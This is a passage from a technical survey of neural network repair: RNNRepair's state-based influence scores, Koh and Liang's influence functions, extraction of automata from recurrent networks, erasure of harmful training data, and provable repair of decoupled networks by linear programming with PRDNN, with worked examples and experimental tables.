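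Xie and colleagues used two common designs, the LSTM and the GRU, which have gates that control how much of the old hidden state is kept at each step. One network, an LSTM with 100 numbers in its hidden state, classifies MNIST digits by processing each image row by row, in 28 steps. The other two are a GRU that detects toxic comments in the Toxic dataset and an LSTM that classifies sentences from the Sentiment Treebank (SST) as positive or negative.

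This design would be hard for a constraint-based method like NNrepair to handle. A changed weight in G is used at every step, so from the second step on it multiplies values it has already altered. The conditions on the weights are then nonlinear, even with every ReLU fixed as on or off.

### Influence functions

The influence of a training example on a prediction is how much training on that example changed the prediction. The direct way to measure it is to remove the example, retrain the network and compare the two predictions, but doing this for thousands of examples takes far too long. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, adapted a faster method from robust statistics.

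Let L(z, θ) be the loss, or error, of a model with parameters θ on an example z, and let θ̂ be the parameters that minimise the average loss over n training examples. If z receives a little extra weight ε in that average, the best parameters shift at the rate

dθ̂/dε = −H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ̂)

The gradient ∇L points in the direction in which the loss on z rises fastest. H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss, and it measures how fast that loss rises as the parameters move away from θ̂ in each direction. Removing z is the same as setting ε to −1/n, so the predicted parameter change is (1/n) H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ̂).

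For example, suppose a model with a single parameter θ estimates a number from the training values 1, 2, 3 and 10, with the loss ½(θ − z)². The best θ is the mean, 4. H is 1, and the gradient for the value 10 is 4 − 10 = −6. The predicted change in θ from removing 10 is therefore −6/4 = −1.5, which gives 2.5. Retraining on 1, 2 and 3 gives 2. The estimate is rough because one example in four is a large share of the data, and the estimate improves as n grows.

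For the effect on a test example, Koh and Liang multiply by the gradient of the test loss:

I(z, z_test) = −∇L(z_test, θ̂)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ̂)

A negative value means extra weight on z would lower the test loss, so z was helpful. Other papers reverse the sign. In *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (2020), which applies the method to language models, a positive score means removing the example should lower the model's confidence in its prediction.

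Koh and Liang checked the formula against retraining. They took a test image that a linear classifier of MNIST digits got wrong, then retrained the classifier without each of the 500 most influential training images in turn. The predicted and actual changes in loss matched closely. They also found that similarity is a poor substitute for influence. Some training images that made the model less likely to recognise a 7 were correctly labelled 7s, and a ranking by similarity missed them.

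The derivation assumes that training has reached the exact minimum of a smooth, strictly convex loss, which is not true of deep networks. Koh and Liang argue that the estimates are still useful. Forming and inverting the Hessian also takes a lot of computation, on the order of np² + p³ operations for p parameters. They avoid this by approximating the product of H⁻¹ and the test gradient in a series of steps that each require little computation. They do this once per test example and reuse the result for every training example.

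### The trouble with gradients over time

Xie and colleagues expect influence functions to work poorly on recurrent networks because the formula depends on gradients. The gradient for an early segment passes back through every later step, and each step multiplies it by some factor. If the factor is 0.8, only 0.2% of the gradient remains after 28 steps. This is the vanishing gradient problem. Factors above 1 cause exploding gradients instead. LSTMs and GRUs reduce the effect but do not remove it.

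The formula has two further drawbacks for repair. It gives one score for a whole test input, although the error may come from a single word. A repair method may also have to score many candidates to choose helpful new examples, which is slow if each score requires gradients of the whole network.

### Turning hidden states into a small map

RNNRepair replaces the gradients with a simplified model of the network's behaviour, hence the term "model-based" in its subtitle. The method runs the network on all the training data, records every hidden state, and groups similar ones into abstract states. It groups them with a Gaussian mixture model, which treats the hidden states as points from K overlapping bell-shaped clouds. The mixture model estimates the centre and shape of each cloud, then assigns each point to the cloud that most probably produced it.

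The number of clusters, K, is hard to choose because there is no correct grouping to compare against. Xie and colleagues reason that hidden states in the same cluster, or abstract state, should lead to the same label. For each abstract state, they calculate the share of hidden states to which Y gives each label, and they call these shares confidence scores. If Y labels 70 of 100 hidden states positive and 30 negative, the scores are 0.7 and 0.3. The abstract state's stability is its highest score, in this case 0.7. RNNRepair starts with K = 1 and adds clusters until the average stability reaches a chosen threshold.

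The threshold needs to be chosen carefully. If every hidden state had its own cluster, stability would be perfect, but the map would be useless because no two inputs would ever share an abstract state.

One of the paper's examples follows an image of an 8 through the LSTM. The last column gives the confidence score of the network's current label in the abstract state it has reached:

| Rows read | Provisional label | Confidence score |
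|---|---|---|
| 9 | 7 | 0.350 |
| 11 | 3 | 0.227 |
| 13 | 2 | 0.378 |
| 15 | 3 | 0.476 |
| 17 | 0 | 0.645 |
| 20 | 9 | 0.493 |
| 28 | 8 | 0.977 |

The provisional labels make some sense to a person, since the top of an 8 can look like the start of a 7, and its upper loop can look like a 0. The low early scores reflect ambiguity in the partly read image.

The trace of an input is the sequence of abstract states and segments (q₀, x₁, q₁, …, xₙ, qₙ). RNNRepair builds a table I from the traces of all the training samples. The entry I(q, s) is the set of training samples in which segment s arrives while the network is in abstract state q. Xie and colleagues call this table an influence function too, although it contains no derivatives. For images, the method can first group similar pixel rows, because rows rarely repeat exactly.

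The state in each entry separates different uses of the same word. "The pencil has a sharp point" and "It is not polite to point at people" both contain "point", but the network may be in a different state when it reaches the word in each sentence. If so, when a new sentence uses "point" in one of those two states, only the sentence that shares that state counts as influential for it.

To compare whole inputs, RNNRepair records the identity of the abstract state, its confidence scores, and the provisional label at each step. These records form the input's temporal feature. RNNRepair defines a training sample's influence on a test input as the similarity of their temporal features. The similarity measure depends on the data. For example, it can be a distance for images of equal size, or the Jaccard measure, which compares sets by their overlap, for sentences of different lengths.

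A high score means that the two inputs took similar paths through the network. Unlike Koh and Liang's score, it does not estimate what would happen if the training sample were removed, and it does not depend on the sample's true label or training loss. Koh and Liang's warning about similarity applies here to some extent, although RNNRepair compares the network's internal states rather than raw pixels.

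The temporal features retain most of the information the network uses. Xie and colleagues trained a simple linear classifier on these features alone, and it reached 97.50% accuracy on MNIST and 89.04% on Toxic, compared with 98.45% and 92.08% for the original networks. The confidence scores contributed most, reaching 97.34% and 88.90% on their own, while state identities alone reached 80.01% and 63.00%.

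### Finding mislabelled training images

To test the influence scores, Xie and colleagues took the 1s and 7s from MNIST, changed the labels of 30% of the training 7s to 1, and trained a classifier. They ranked the training images by their influence on its test errors and counted the mislabeled ones near the top. They compared RNNRepair with Koh and Liang's method, a random order, and SGD-influence, a 2019 method that traces influence through the training steps.

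SGD-influence found wrong labels fastest overall, but many of these did little harm because the trained network still classified the images as 7s. Xie and colleagues therefore made a separate count of the mislabelled images that the network classified as 1s, which they call influential flips. RNNRepair and Koh and Liang's method did better on this count than the other two. The count is somewhat biased towards RNNRepair, whose score includes the network's own labels and so tends to match a 7 misread as a 1 with training images that the network also reads as 1s. RNNRepair also did well on a more independent test, which measured how many test errors disappeared after the wrong labels found were corrected.

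The good performance of Koh and Liang's method weakens the claim that gradient-based influence fails on recurrent networks, at least for sequences of 28 steps. The case for RNNRepair here rests more on speed:

| Method | Time to analyse the errors | One-time preparation |
|---|---|---|
| RNNRepair | 1.16 s | 76.37 s |
| Koh and Liang | 70.13 s | none reported |
| SGD-influence | 5,690.66 s | none reported |

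RNNRepair takes 77.53 seconds in total for a single analysis, slightly longer than Koh and Liang's method. It saves time when many queries use the same state model, as in the search for new training samples. Retraining changes the hidden states, so another round of repair would need a new state model.

### Adding more influential images

The first remedy is for errors that arise from an input as a whole. Suppose the network assigns an image x of class t to class m. RNNRepair finds the training samples with the most influence on x and separates those of class t from those of class m. Xie and colleagues found that far more of these samples usually belong to class m, and they take this to explain the error.

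The method then creates new samples of class t by slightly rotating, shifting or shearing the influential samples that already belong to this class. It keeps a new sample x′ only if

score(x′, x) > the highest score(z, x) of any influential sample z of class m

RNNRepair then trains the network on the original data plus these samples. It uses x to select the samples but never adds altered copies of x to the training set.

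For the experiment, Xie and colleagues wanted errors that were not accidents of one training run. They trained seven models for different numbers of epochs (passes through the training data) and found 23 test images that all seven misclassified. They then added 161 synthetic images, which is seven for each error. As a control, they drew 161 images at random from the same synthetic pool. They trained 50 models on each version of the training data and counted how many of the 23 errors each model corrected:

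| Training data | Average number fixed | Share fixed | Errors that no model fixed | Errors that all 50 models fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.3 | 5.7% | 8 | 0 |
| With 161 random synthetic images | 4.3 | 18.7% | 4 | 0 |
| With 161 images chosen by RNNRepair | 11.7 | 50.9% | 0 | 5 |

Retraining on the original data, with no new images, corrects some errors by chance, which accounts for the 5.7%. The random control shows that synthetic images help a little wherever they come from. The gap between 18.7% and 50.9% is therefore good evidence that the influence score selects useful images. However, seven of the 23 errors persisted in at least 80% of the models trained on RNNRepair's images.

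Training 50 models makes the averages steadier, but there are still only 23 images, all chosen because they were difficult. The same images guided the selection and served as the test, so the experiment measures efficacy but not generalisation to similar errors. The repair results also leave out accuracy on the other test images, which would show any drawdown. This omission is significant because the method trains a whole new set of weights.

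### The word "lulz"

The second remedy is for errors caused by a segment that the network rarely processed from the same state during training. RNNRepair flags each segment xᵢ of a misclassified input for which I(qᵢ₋₁, xᵢ) contains fewer than γ training samples. The experiments used γ = 5.

Xie and colleagues illustrate this with the text "Just noticed who gave that lulz", which is positive but which the network classifies as negative. ("Lulz" is internet slang for laughs.) After each word they give the provisional label and the number of training samples in which the word follows the same state:

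| Word | Provisional label | Training samples |
|---|---|---|
| Just | positive | 43 |
| noticed | positive | 11 |
| who | positive | 19 |
| gave | positive | 5 |
| that | positive | 89 |
| lulz | negative | 0 |

The label changes at "lulz", and no training sample contains this word in this state. "Gave" has exactly five samples, just enough to pass the threshold, so "lulz" is the only suspect word.

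RNNRepair fixes the error by training the network on examples of what it has missed. It selects m training sentences of the correct class, here positive, inserts "lulz" into each one at the point where the network is in the matching state, and trains the network again. For example, if the network is in the matching state after "that" in the positive sentence "The film that made me laugh", the new training sentence is "The film that lulz made me laugh", still labelled positive. The new sentence is ungrammatical, but it presents "lulz" in the matching state with the correct label.

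The paper's formula for this step appears to contain a mistake. In it, the m sentences come from I(qᵢ₋₁, xᵢ), the set of sentences in which the flagged word already follows the state. This set is empty for "lulz" and contains fewer than five sentences for any flagged word, but the experiments use up to 45. The method presumably draws from all sentences of the correct class that pass through the state, whatever word comes next.

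Xie and colleagues selected 23 misclassified texts from Toxic and 115 from SST. Their control inserted the same flagged words into randomly chosen sentences. They trained each version for 40 epochs, as for the original network, and repeated this with ten random seeds. The table gives the share of errors corrected:

| Sentences used (m) | Toxic, random | Toxic, RNNRepair | SST, random | SST, RNNRepair |
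|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 43.63% | 50.00% | 26.09% | 30.43% |
| 15 | 63.18% | 65.64% | 21.74% | 52.17% |
| 25 | 65.91% | 72.73% | 47.83% | 60.87% |
| 35 | 66.36% | 81.82% | 47.83% | 65.22% |
| 45 | 61.36% | 81.82% | 60.86% | 65.22% |

RNNRepair did better than the control at every setting. But the control also corrected many errors, coming within 4.4 percentage points with 45 sentences on SST, so adding the missing word anywhere seems to help. The advantage of matching the state ranged from 2.5 to 30.4 points and did not vary consistently with the number of insertions. It was largest with 45 sentences on Toxic but with 15 on SST. The Toxic figures call for some caution because they do not fit the stated 23 cases, even as averages over ten seeds.

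The remedy assumes that inserting a word does not change a sentence's true label. Xie and colleagues justify this by choosing sentences with the same label as the misclassified text. The assumption is reasonable for "lulz". It is also reasonable for "heck" in another of their examples, "Who the heck is Ramona anyway", which the network wrongly classifies as negative after reading that word. Inserting "heck" into harmless comments correctly teaches the network that the word does not make a comment negative. The assumption may not be reasonable for other words. If the flagged word were an insult that a harmless comment merely quoted, the same procedure would add insults to other comments and label them harmless.

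Xie and colleagues also did not try to repair negative texts that the network classified as positive, because these usually depend on the meaning of the whole sentence and no single word stands out. They leave these errors to future work. They also skipped errors caused by words with no embedding, the list of numbers that represents a word to the network. For these words, the list is all zeros. The results therefore cover errors that suit the method.

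### Better maps of recurrent networks

RNNRepair's state model is an automaton extracted from a recurrent network. It has a finite number of states and rules for moving between them as it reads each symbol. Researchers in the 1990s had already extracted automata from small recurrent networks, and later work extended this to LSTMs and GRUs. Most of these methods are designed to reproduce the network's predictions, which can require an exhaustive search for its transitions. RNNRepair can skip this search because an approximate model is enough to find related training samples.

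In *Weighted Automata Extraction and Explanation of Recurrent Neural Networks* (2023), Wei, Zhang and colleagues examine why such maps are often inaccurate for natural language. They extract weighted automata, in which each word has a table of probabilities for moving between states. They fill the tables by counting transitions in the training data, but most words are too rare for this to work well. In a dataset of news titles with 205,927 words, 20,317 of them distinct, they estimate that the median word occurs about twice, so with 40 abstract states, most rows in its table are empty.

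The same scarcity affects RNNRepair's search for suspicious words. A word that occurs twice in the training data has fewer than five samples in every state, so RNNRepair would flag it in any misclassified text, whether or not it caused the error. In the "lulz" example, the change of label at that word is stronger evidence than its low count, but the formal rule uses only the count.

Wei and colleagues fill an empty row by combining the transition counts of similar states. Suppose a word has moved the network from state 1 to state 1 once and to state 2 three times, and from state 2 to each of these states once. No transitions from state 3 have been recorded for this word. State 3 is closer to state 1 than to state 2, so state 1's counts get twice the weight. The weighted counts are 2 × (1, 3) + 1 × (1, 1) = (3, 7), which give probabilities of 0.3 for moving to state 1 and 0.7 for moving to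 state 2. The method also allows for words that leave the state unchanged. If the chance of this is one half, the row for state 3 becomes (0.15, 0.35, 0.5).

An automaton also forgets earlier context, because it keeps only the current state where the network keeps a whole vector. To soften this, Wei and colleagues add a fixed probability of staying in the same state at every word. They also create extra sentences with synonyms and unknown words to observe more transitions. The table shows how often the automaton chose the same label as an LSTM on test data as they added each step:

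| Extraction method | News titles | Toxic |
|---|---|---|
| Empty rows left at zero | 26% | 57% |
| Empty rows filled from similar states | 80% | 91% |
| With added probability of staying | 82% | 92% |
| With extra sentences | 84% | 94% |

These percentages measure agreement with the network, not correctness. Even the best automaton differs from the network on about one news title in six, so a proof about the automaton would not necessarily hold for the network.

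*PAFL*, by Ishimoto, Kondo and colleagues, locates faults in recurrent networks by extracting a probabilistic automaton and assigning suspiciousness scores to n-grams, short sequences of n consecutive states. They note that earlier methods for finding faulty neurons do not apply to these networks, whose internal states change with the input. A sequence can reveal a problem that no single state does and that RNNRepair's count of samples per state and word would miss. They also report that the scores pick out data samples closely linked to errors significantly better than random selection does. Overall, PAFL did better in 66.74% of their experimental settings, so its advantage was not consistent. It finds suspicious behaviour but leaves the repair to another method.

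### Erasing harmful examples

RNNRepair adds new training examples to outweigh the harmful ones. In *Repairing Neural Networks by Leaving the Right Past Behind*, Tanno, Pradier and colleagues (2022) instead identify the examples behind a set of failures and erase their effect from the existing network. They tested this method on image classifiers.

Testing every possible removal would again require endless retraining, so Tanno and colleagues reverse the question. They train the network briefly on the failed inputs with their correct labels, then check which of the original training examples it now fits less well. For a training example z, the score is

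r(z) = log p(z | θ̂) − log p(z | θ̂₊F)

where p(z | θ) is the probability that the network gives to the label of z, θ̂ are the original parameters, and θ̂₊F are the parameters after training on the failures F. A positive score means that z conflicts with the correct labels of the failures. Koh and Liang's formula is a special case, up to its sign, in which the extra training consists of a single step.

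The extra training could easily damage the network, so Tanno and colleagues use elastic weight consolidation, a technique for training a network on new tasks while preserving its performance on old ones. It penalises changes to a parameter more heavily the more the fit to the original data depends on that parameter. To erase the influence of the harmful examples, they apply the same penalty while training the network to assign lower probability to those examples' labels.

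Sotoudeh and Thakur, among others, object to retraining from scratch partly because the new network may differ greatly from the original. This objection applies to RNNRepair, which trains the network again after changing the data.

Their experiments are also better suited to measuring generalisation and drawdown. They trained networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10 after swapping some labels between similar classes, such as 1 and 7 or cat and dog. They used half of the misclassified test images to find harmful examples and kept the other half for testing. They used a third group, images the network had classified correctly, to check whether the repair did damage. To judge the search on its own, they removed the examples it found and fine-tuned the network on the remaining data. Their score gave the largest gain on the failures without reducing accuracy on the third group.

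Wrong labels were only part of the problem. With a training set of just 3,000 MNIST images, removing about 1,000 of the highest-scoring ones corrected more failures than removing every mislabeled image. In another test, Tanno and colleagues added random noise to 30% of the training images in four classes. The images selected by their score were mostly ambiguous ones, such as badly written digits, rather than noisy ones. The ambiguous images were the better ones to remove, since removing all the noisy images barely helped. A visible defect in the training data may therefore have little to do with a given failure.

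In *Retaining Beneficial Information from Detrimental Data for Neural Network Repair*, Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2023) object that an example can be harmful in one respect and useful in another, so erasing everything the network learned from it may reduce performance. A mislabelled photograph of a cat, for instance, still contains information about what animals look like. They aim to keep the useful part of what the network learned from such examples.

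Erasing data also connects repair with machine unlearning, which removes the effect of chosen training data from a network, usually to protect privacy. *PRUNE*, from 2025, applies a repair technique, patching the network, to achieve unlearning that can be certified. Unlearning normally starts with the data to remove already specified, but a repair method must first find the harmful examples. In Tanno and colleagues' noise experiment, the most obvious candidates were not the harmful ones.

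## Proved repair by linear programming: decoupled networks

Neither NNrepair nor RNNRepair guarantees that the final classifier is correct, even on the inputs the repair targeted. NNrepair avoided the ReLUs after the repaired layer by using an activation pattern as the oracle instead of the label. Goldberger, Adi and colleagues (2020), in *Minimal Modifications of Deep Neural Networks using Verification*, had already tried a more direct approach, keeping the label as the oracle and using a verifier to handle the ReLUs.

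### A verifier that searches for weights

Goldberger and colleagues reverse the usual search: they fix the input and let the verifier look for weights. Their small example has two inputs, two hidden neurons and two outputs:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − 2x₂), h₂ = ReLU(2x₁ − x₂)

y₁ = h₁ − h₂, y₂ = −h₁ + h₂

For the input (3, 4), h₁ is 0 and h₂ is 2, so the outputs are −2 and 2 and the network chooses class 2. Suppose the correct class is 1. With unknown changes w₁ to w₄ added to the four weights of the first layer, the first output for this input becomes

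y₁ = ReLU(3w₁ + 4w₃ − 5) − ReLU(3w₂ + 4w₄ + 2)

and y₂ is the same expression with the opposite sign. This is itself a small ReLU network, whose inputs are the w's. A verifier can therefore search for values between −δ and δ that make y₁ at least as large as y₂. Repeating the search with larger and smaller limits δ finds the smallest possible change, up to a small tolerance. In this example it is 2/7, because w₂ = w₄ = −2/7 is just enough to turn h₂ off and produce a tie, which the condition allows. If only the output weights may change, the smallest limit is 1.

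The search becomes slow when there are many inputs to correct. Each input needs its own copy of the repaired layer and the layers after it, and all the copies share the same w's. The verifier may have to split every ReLU in every copy into its on and off cases, so the time can grow exponentially.

Changing only the last layer leaves no ReLUs to split, so minimising the ℓ∞ norm of the weight changes is a linear program. Goldberger and colleagues thought that the absolute values in the ℓ1 norm ruled out a linear program, so they used the verifier Marabou for that norm. Adding one variable per weight would have made the ℓ1 problem a linear program too.

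All their experiments changed only the last layer. In one set, they removed watermarks from an MNIST classifier. A watermark is an image that the owner has trained the network to label in an unexpected way, as proof of ownership. Removing it means finding the smallest weight change that alters the label of a given input, which is the same problem as repair. The classifier had 100 watermarks and an accuracy of 97%. Removing one watermark with the smallest ℓ∞ change lowered accuracy to 87% on average. The smallest ℓ1 change lowered it to 94% on average, but to 56% in the worst case. Removing 25 watermarks with the ℓ∞ norm left an average accuracy of about 9%, no better than guessing. A provably smallest change can therefore greatly reduce accuracy, because the norm measures the change in the weights and not the change in behaviour.

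The other experiment used an ACAS Xu network that broke a rule about when to advise weak turns. Goldberger and colleagues repaired one counterexample, used the verifier to check the whole rule, added the next counterexample to the list and repeated the process. They stopped after several days, while the verifier was still checking the third repair.

### One weight, two effects

Sotoudeh and Thakur trace the difficulty with inner layers to the coupling described earlier: a weight sets both the linear function inside a region and the borders of that region. Their full example network has one more hidden neuron than the cut-down version:

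h₁ = ReLU(−x), h₂ = ReLU(x), h₃ = ReLU(x − 1), y = −h₁ − h₂ + h₃

For positive x, h₁ is off and the two versions agree. Raising the x-to-h₃ weight from 1 to 2 changes the slope of the output where h₃ is on from 0 to 1, and moves the border where h₃ turns on from x = 1 to x = 0.5. A solver looking for a new weight has to account for every such move across all listed inputs and all later neurons.

### Two channels

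Sotoudeh and Thakur solve this by giving the two effects separate weights. A decoupled network has two channels, which both receive the same input. The activation channel is a copy of the original network, used only to determine which neurons are on. The value channel computes the output, but each of its neurons is on only when the matching neuron in the activation channel is on. A value neuron that is on outputs its sum unchanged, even if the sum is negative, and one that is off outputs zero.

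At first both channels have the same weights, so the decoupled network computes the same function as the original. A repair then changes one layer's weights in the value channel but not in the activation channel, so the borders between regions don't move.

For a network with three layers of weights, the output for an input x is

N(x) = W₃ D₂ W₂ D₁ W₁ x

where the W's are the weight matrices of the value channel. Each D is a diagonal matrix from the activation channel, with a 1 for every neuron that is on and a 0 for every neuron that is off. (Biases fit into this form as weights on a constant input of 1.) If the second layer changes from W₂ to W₂ + Δ, the output becomes

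N′(x) = N(x) + (W₃ D₂) Δ (D₁ W₁ x)

Both brackets are fixed for a given x, so each output equals its old value plus a sum of the unknown weight changes Δ, each multiplied by a known number. These numbers form the Jacobian J, the matrix of derivatives of the outputs with respect to the weights, which standard software can compute. In a decoupled network, N(x) + JΔ is exactly the new output for changes of any size, provided they all lie in one layer, whereas in an ordinary network it is an approximation that holds only for small changes.

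A condition such as "output 3 exceeds output 5 at x" is then a linear inequality in Δ, and minimising the ℓ1 or ℓ∞ norm of Δ under such inequalities is an LP. If the LP has no solution, no change to the value weights of that layer can satisfy the specification. A repair may still exist in another layer, or in the same layer of an ordinary network, where the borders can also move.

Changing two layers at once would multiply unknowns by unknowns, so the problem would no longer be linear. Sotoudeh and Thakur suggest using a quadratic solver or repairing one layer after another, but they tested neither. *Minimal Multi-Layer Modifications of Deep Neural Networks*, by Refaeli and Katz, later presented 3M-DNN, a tool for changing several layers.

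The construction also works for smooth activation functions such as tanh. The activation channel applies tanh, and the value channel replaces it with its tangent line at the activation channel's input to tanh. The output is still linear in the value weights of any one layer.

### The linear program for two points

Suppose the example network must satisfy two conditions:

−1 ≤ N′(0.5) ≤ −0.8 and −0.2 ≤ N′(1.5) ≤ 0

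The original network outputs −0.5 and −1, so it violates both. Let Δ₁, Δ₂ and Δ₃ be the changes to the value weights from x to h₁, h₂ and h₃, and let Δ₄ be the change to the bias of h₃.

At x = 0.5 only h₂ is on, and its value is 0.5(1 + Δ₂). At x = 1.5 both h₂ and h₃ are on, with values 1.5(1 + Δ₂) and 1.5(1 + Δ₃) − 1 + Δ₄. The outputs are therefore

N′(0.5) = −0.5 − 0.5Δ₂

N′(1.5) = −1 − 1.5Δ₂ + 1.5Δ₃ + Δ₄

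The first condition requires Δ₂ to be between 0.6 and 1. The second requires

0.8 + 1.5Δ₂ ≤ 1.5Δ₃ + Δ₄ ≤ 1 + 1.5Δ₂

The smallest repair in the ℓ1 norm can be found by hand. Δ₁ appears in neither condition, so it stays at 0. Raising Δ₂ above 0.6 adds to the total and increases the amount that Δ₃ and Δ₄ must contribute, so Δ₂ = 0.6. This leaves the requirement 1.5Δ₃ + Δ₄ ≥ 1.7. Δ₃ contributes more per unit than Δ₄, so the smallest change that meets the requirement is Δ₃ = 1.7/1.5 = 17/15, or about 1.133, with Δ₄ = 0. The total change is about 1.733.

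Putting these values back gives N′(0.5) = −0.5 − 0.3 = −0.8 and N′(1.5) = −1 − 0.9 + 1.7 = −0.2. Both outputs lie on the edge of their permitted ranges, as is usual for LP solutions.

This repair depends on the decoupling. In an ordinary network with the same new weights, h₃ would be ReLU(2.133x − 1), which is positive above about x = 0.47. At x = 0.5 it would add 0.067 to the output, giving −0.733 and breaking the first condition.

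However, the repaired network has a jump at x = 1 that the original lacked. Its output is close to −1.6 just below x = 1 and close to −0.47 just above. The new weight makes h₃ equal to 1.133 at x = 1, but the activation channel keeps h₃ off until x reaches 1. An ordinary ReLU network is always continuous, because a neuron's value is zero at the point where it turns on.

### From points to regions

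In the earlier example, the smallest last-layer repairs kept the output between −0.8 and −0.4 at both ends of the interval from 0.5 to 1.5, but not at x = 1, where the slope changes. Sotoudeh and Thakur avoid this problem by also constraining the output at such points.

Within a linear region, every input is a weighted average of the region's vertices, or corners. Because the network is affine there, the input's output is the same weighted average of the vertices' outputs. The permitted set of outputs B is a polytope, so it contains every weighted average of its points. If the outputs at all the vertices lie in B, so do the outputs for the infinitely many other inputs in the region. Conversely, if the output at any vertex lies outside B, the network violates the property.

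This argument works for repair only because any change to the value channel leaves the regions and their vertices in place. In an ordinary network, a new weight in an inner layer would move the borders, and the old vertices would no longer be the right points to check. Sotoudeh and Thakur call the vertices key points and reduce the region specification to a point specification that contains only them.

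In the example, the interval from 0.5 to 1.5 covers parts of two regions that meet at x = 1. This input appears twice, once for each region, because the repaired network may jump there:

| Key point | Region | Output after the repair |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 to 1 | −0.5 − 0.5Δ₂ |
| 1 | 0.5 to 1 | −1 − Δ₂ |
| 1 | 1 to 1.5 | −1 − Δ₂ + Δ₃ + Δ₄ |
| 1.5 | 1 to 1.5 | −1 − 1.5Δ₂ + 1.5Δ₃ + Δ₄ |

The paper's third row omits Δ₃ + Δ₄, which its own rule for borders requires, but the omission does not affect the solution. The first row must be at most −0.4, so Δ₂ ≥ −0.2, and the second must be at least −0.8, so Δ₂ ≤ −0.2. Together these give Δ₂ = −0.2. With the other changes at zero, the four outputs are −0.4, −0.8, −0.8 and −0.7, and the property holds on the whole interval.

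### Why two dimensions is the limit

The method needs a list of all the linear regions that overlap the specification, which the tool SyReNN computes (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2021). For a two-dimensional specification, SyReNN starts with the whole polygon and goes through the network layer by layer. Wherever a neuron is on at some corners of a polygon and off at others, SyReNN cuts the polygon along the line where the neuron's sum is zero. It finds the new corners by interpolating along the edges, and continues until no neuron changes state inside any piece.

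In two dimensions, a counter-clockwise list of corners fully describes a polygon, since each edge joins two neighbours in the list. In higher dimensions, the program must also keep track of faces of every dimension, and Sotoudeh and Thakur found the overhead too large. They also cite theoretical results that the number of regions grows with dimension, on the order of mⁿ for a network with m neurons and an n-dimensional specification. For an ACAS Xu network, which has 300 neurons, this is 90,000 in two dimensions and more than two trillion in five. Eight two-dimensional slices actually had between about 31,000 and 39,000 regions each, and SyReNN took 10 to 13 seconds per slice.

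Property φ8 is a five-dimensional box, so the method can't repair it as a whole. The method can repair specifications that are themselves lines or planes, or selected slices through a larger one.

### SqueezeNet and misleading photographs

Sotoudeh and Thakur compared their tool, PRDNN, with two kinds of fine-tuning in three experiments. Ordinary fine-tuning changed all the weights and ran until the network was correct on the whole repair set. Modified fine-tuning changed one layer, penalised large changes, and stopped when accuracy on a held-out quarter of the repair set began to fall.

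The first experiment was a point repair of SqueezeNet, which has 727,626 parameters. The version tested distinguishes nine classes. It classifies 93.6% of ordinary photographs correctly, but only 18.6% of 752 "natural adversarial examples", which are unaltered photographs that image classifiers commonly get wrong. PRDNN tried to repair each of ten layers separately. With up to 400 photographs in the repair set, it found a repair in every layer. With all 752, it found a repair in seven layers, proved that no repair existed in two others, and ran out of time on the last.

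PRDNN and ordinary fine-tuning both reached 100% efficacy. The table compares their drawdown, in percentage points, and running time. For fine-tuning, it gives the range over two training settings.

| Photographs | PRDNN drawdown, best layer | PRDNN drawdown, worst layer | PRDNN time, best layer | Fine-tuning drawdown | Fine-tuning time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.6 | 39.0 | 1 min 39 s | 8.2–10.2 | 5–9 min |
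| 200 | 1.1 | 40.8 | 2 min 51 s | 9.6 | 12–27 min |
| 400 | 5.1 | 51.4 | 4 min 45 s | 11.1–13.8 | 34–69 min |
| 752 | 5.3 | 58.8 | 8 min 28 s | 13.4–15.4 | 82–153 min |

In the best layer, PRDNN did less damage than fine-tuning and was much faster. But the choice of layer mattered more than the choice of method, since a provably smallest repair of the worst layer had a drawdown of up to 58.8 points. Later layers were consistently better than early ones. A user who doesn't know the best layer in advance has to try them all, which took 4 hours 10 minutes for the 752 photographs, or 1 hour 26 minutes with the layers in parallel. The reported drawdown for the best layer is also slightly too low, because the same roughly 500 photographs were used to choose that layer and to measure its drawdown.

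Modified fine-tuning caused no drawdown, but it repaired little, reaching at most 28% accuracy on the repair set. This experiment could not measure generalisation because the misleading photographs share no feature that would let a repair carry over to others.

### Digits in fog

The second experiment used an MNIST classifier that was 96.5% accurate on clean digits and 19.5% accurate on digits with artificial fog. The specification required the network to give the correct label at every point on a set of straight lines, each running from a clean image to its foggy version. Points further along a line show the same digit in thicker fog. For 100 lines, SyReNN produced 16,024 key points, each of which had to satisfy nine inequalities, one for each wrong digit.

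PRDNN repaired every line in all the tests. For fine-tuning, Sotoudeh and Thakur drew the same number of random points from the lines. They measured generalisation on 10,000 other foggy digits and drawdown on the clean versions of the same digits. Both are in percentage points:

| Method | Drawdown, 10 lines | Generalisation, 10 lines | Drawdown, 100 lines | Generalisation, 100 lines | Time, 100 lines |
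|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRDNN, middle layer | 1.3 | 30.7 | 2.4 | 42.9 | 10 min 56 s |
| PRDNN, last layer | 5.7 | 32.1 | 5.9 | 46.0 | 18.4 s |
| Fine-tuning, learning rate 0.05 | 56.0 | 4.2 | 31.4 | 37.7 | 3.1 s |
| Fine-tuning, learning rate 0.01 | 8.3 | 27.5 | 3.2 | 60.0 | 1.6 s |

With ten lines, PRDNN was better than fine-tuning on both measures. With 100 lines, the result depended on the learning rate, which controls the size of each training step. At the lower rate, fine-tuning raised accuracy on foggy digits to 79.5%, compared with 65.5% for the better of the two PRDNN repairs, and its drawdown was between theirs. This is a 14-point advantage, though Sotoudeh and Thakur describe fine-tuning's advantage in such cases as slight. At the higher rate, fine-tuning was erratic, and with 50 lines it left the network no more accurate than chance.

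PRDNN's clearest advantages in this experiment are therefore that its proof covers whole lines and that it has no learning rate to tune. A user who has enough examples and cares only about average accuracy in fog may do better with fine-tuning, if its hyperparameters are well chosen. Modified fine-tuning again caused little drawdown, at most 1.9 points, but its generalisation never exceeded 17.9 points.

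### ACAS Xu in slices

The third experiment used network N2,9 and property φ8. Sotoudeh and Thakur chose ten random two-dimensional slices of the five-dimensional box, each containing violations. Because an LP cannot express the "or" in the property, they required at each key point whichever of the two permitted advisories the original network ranked higher there.

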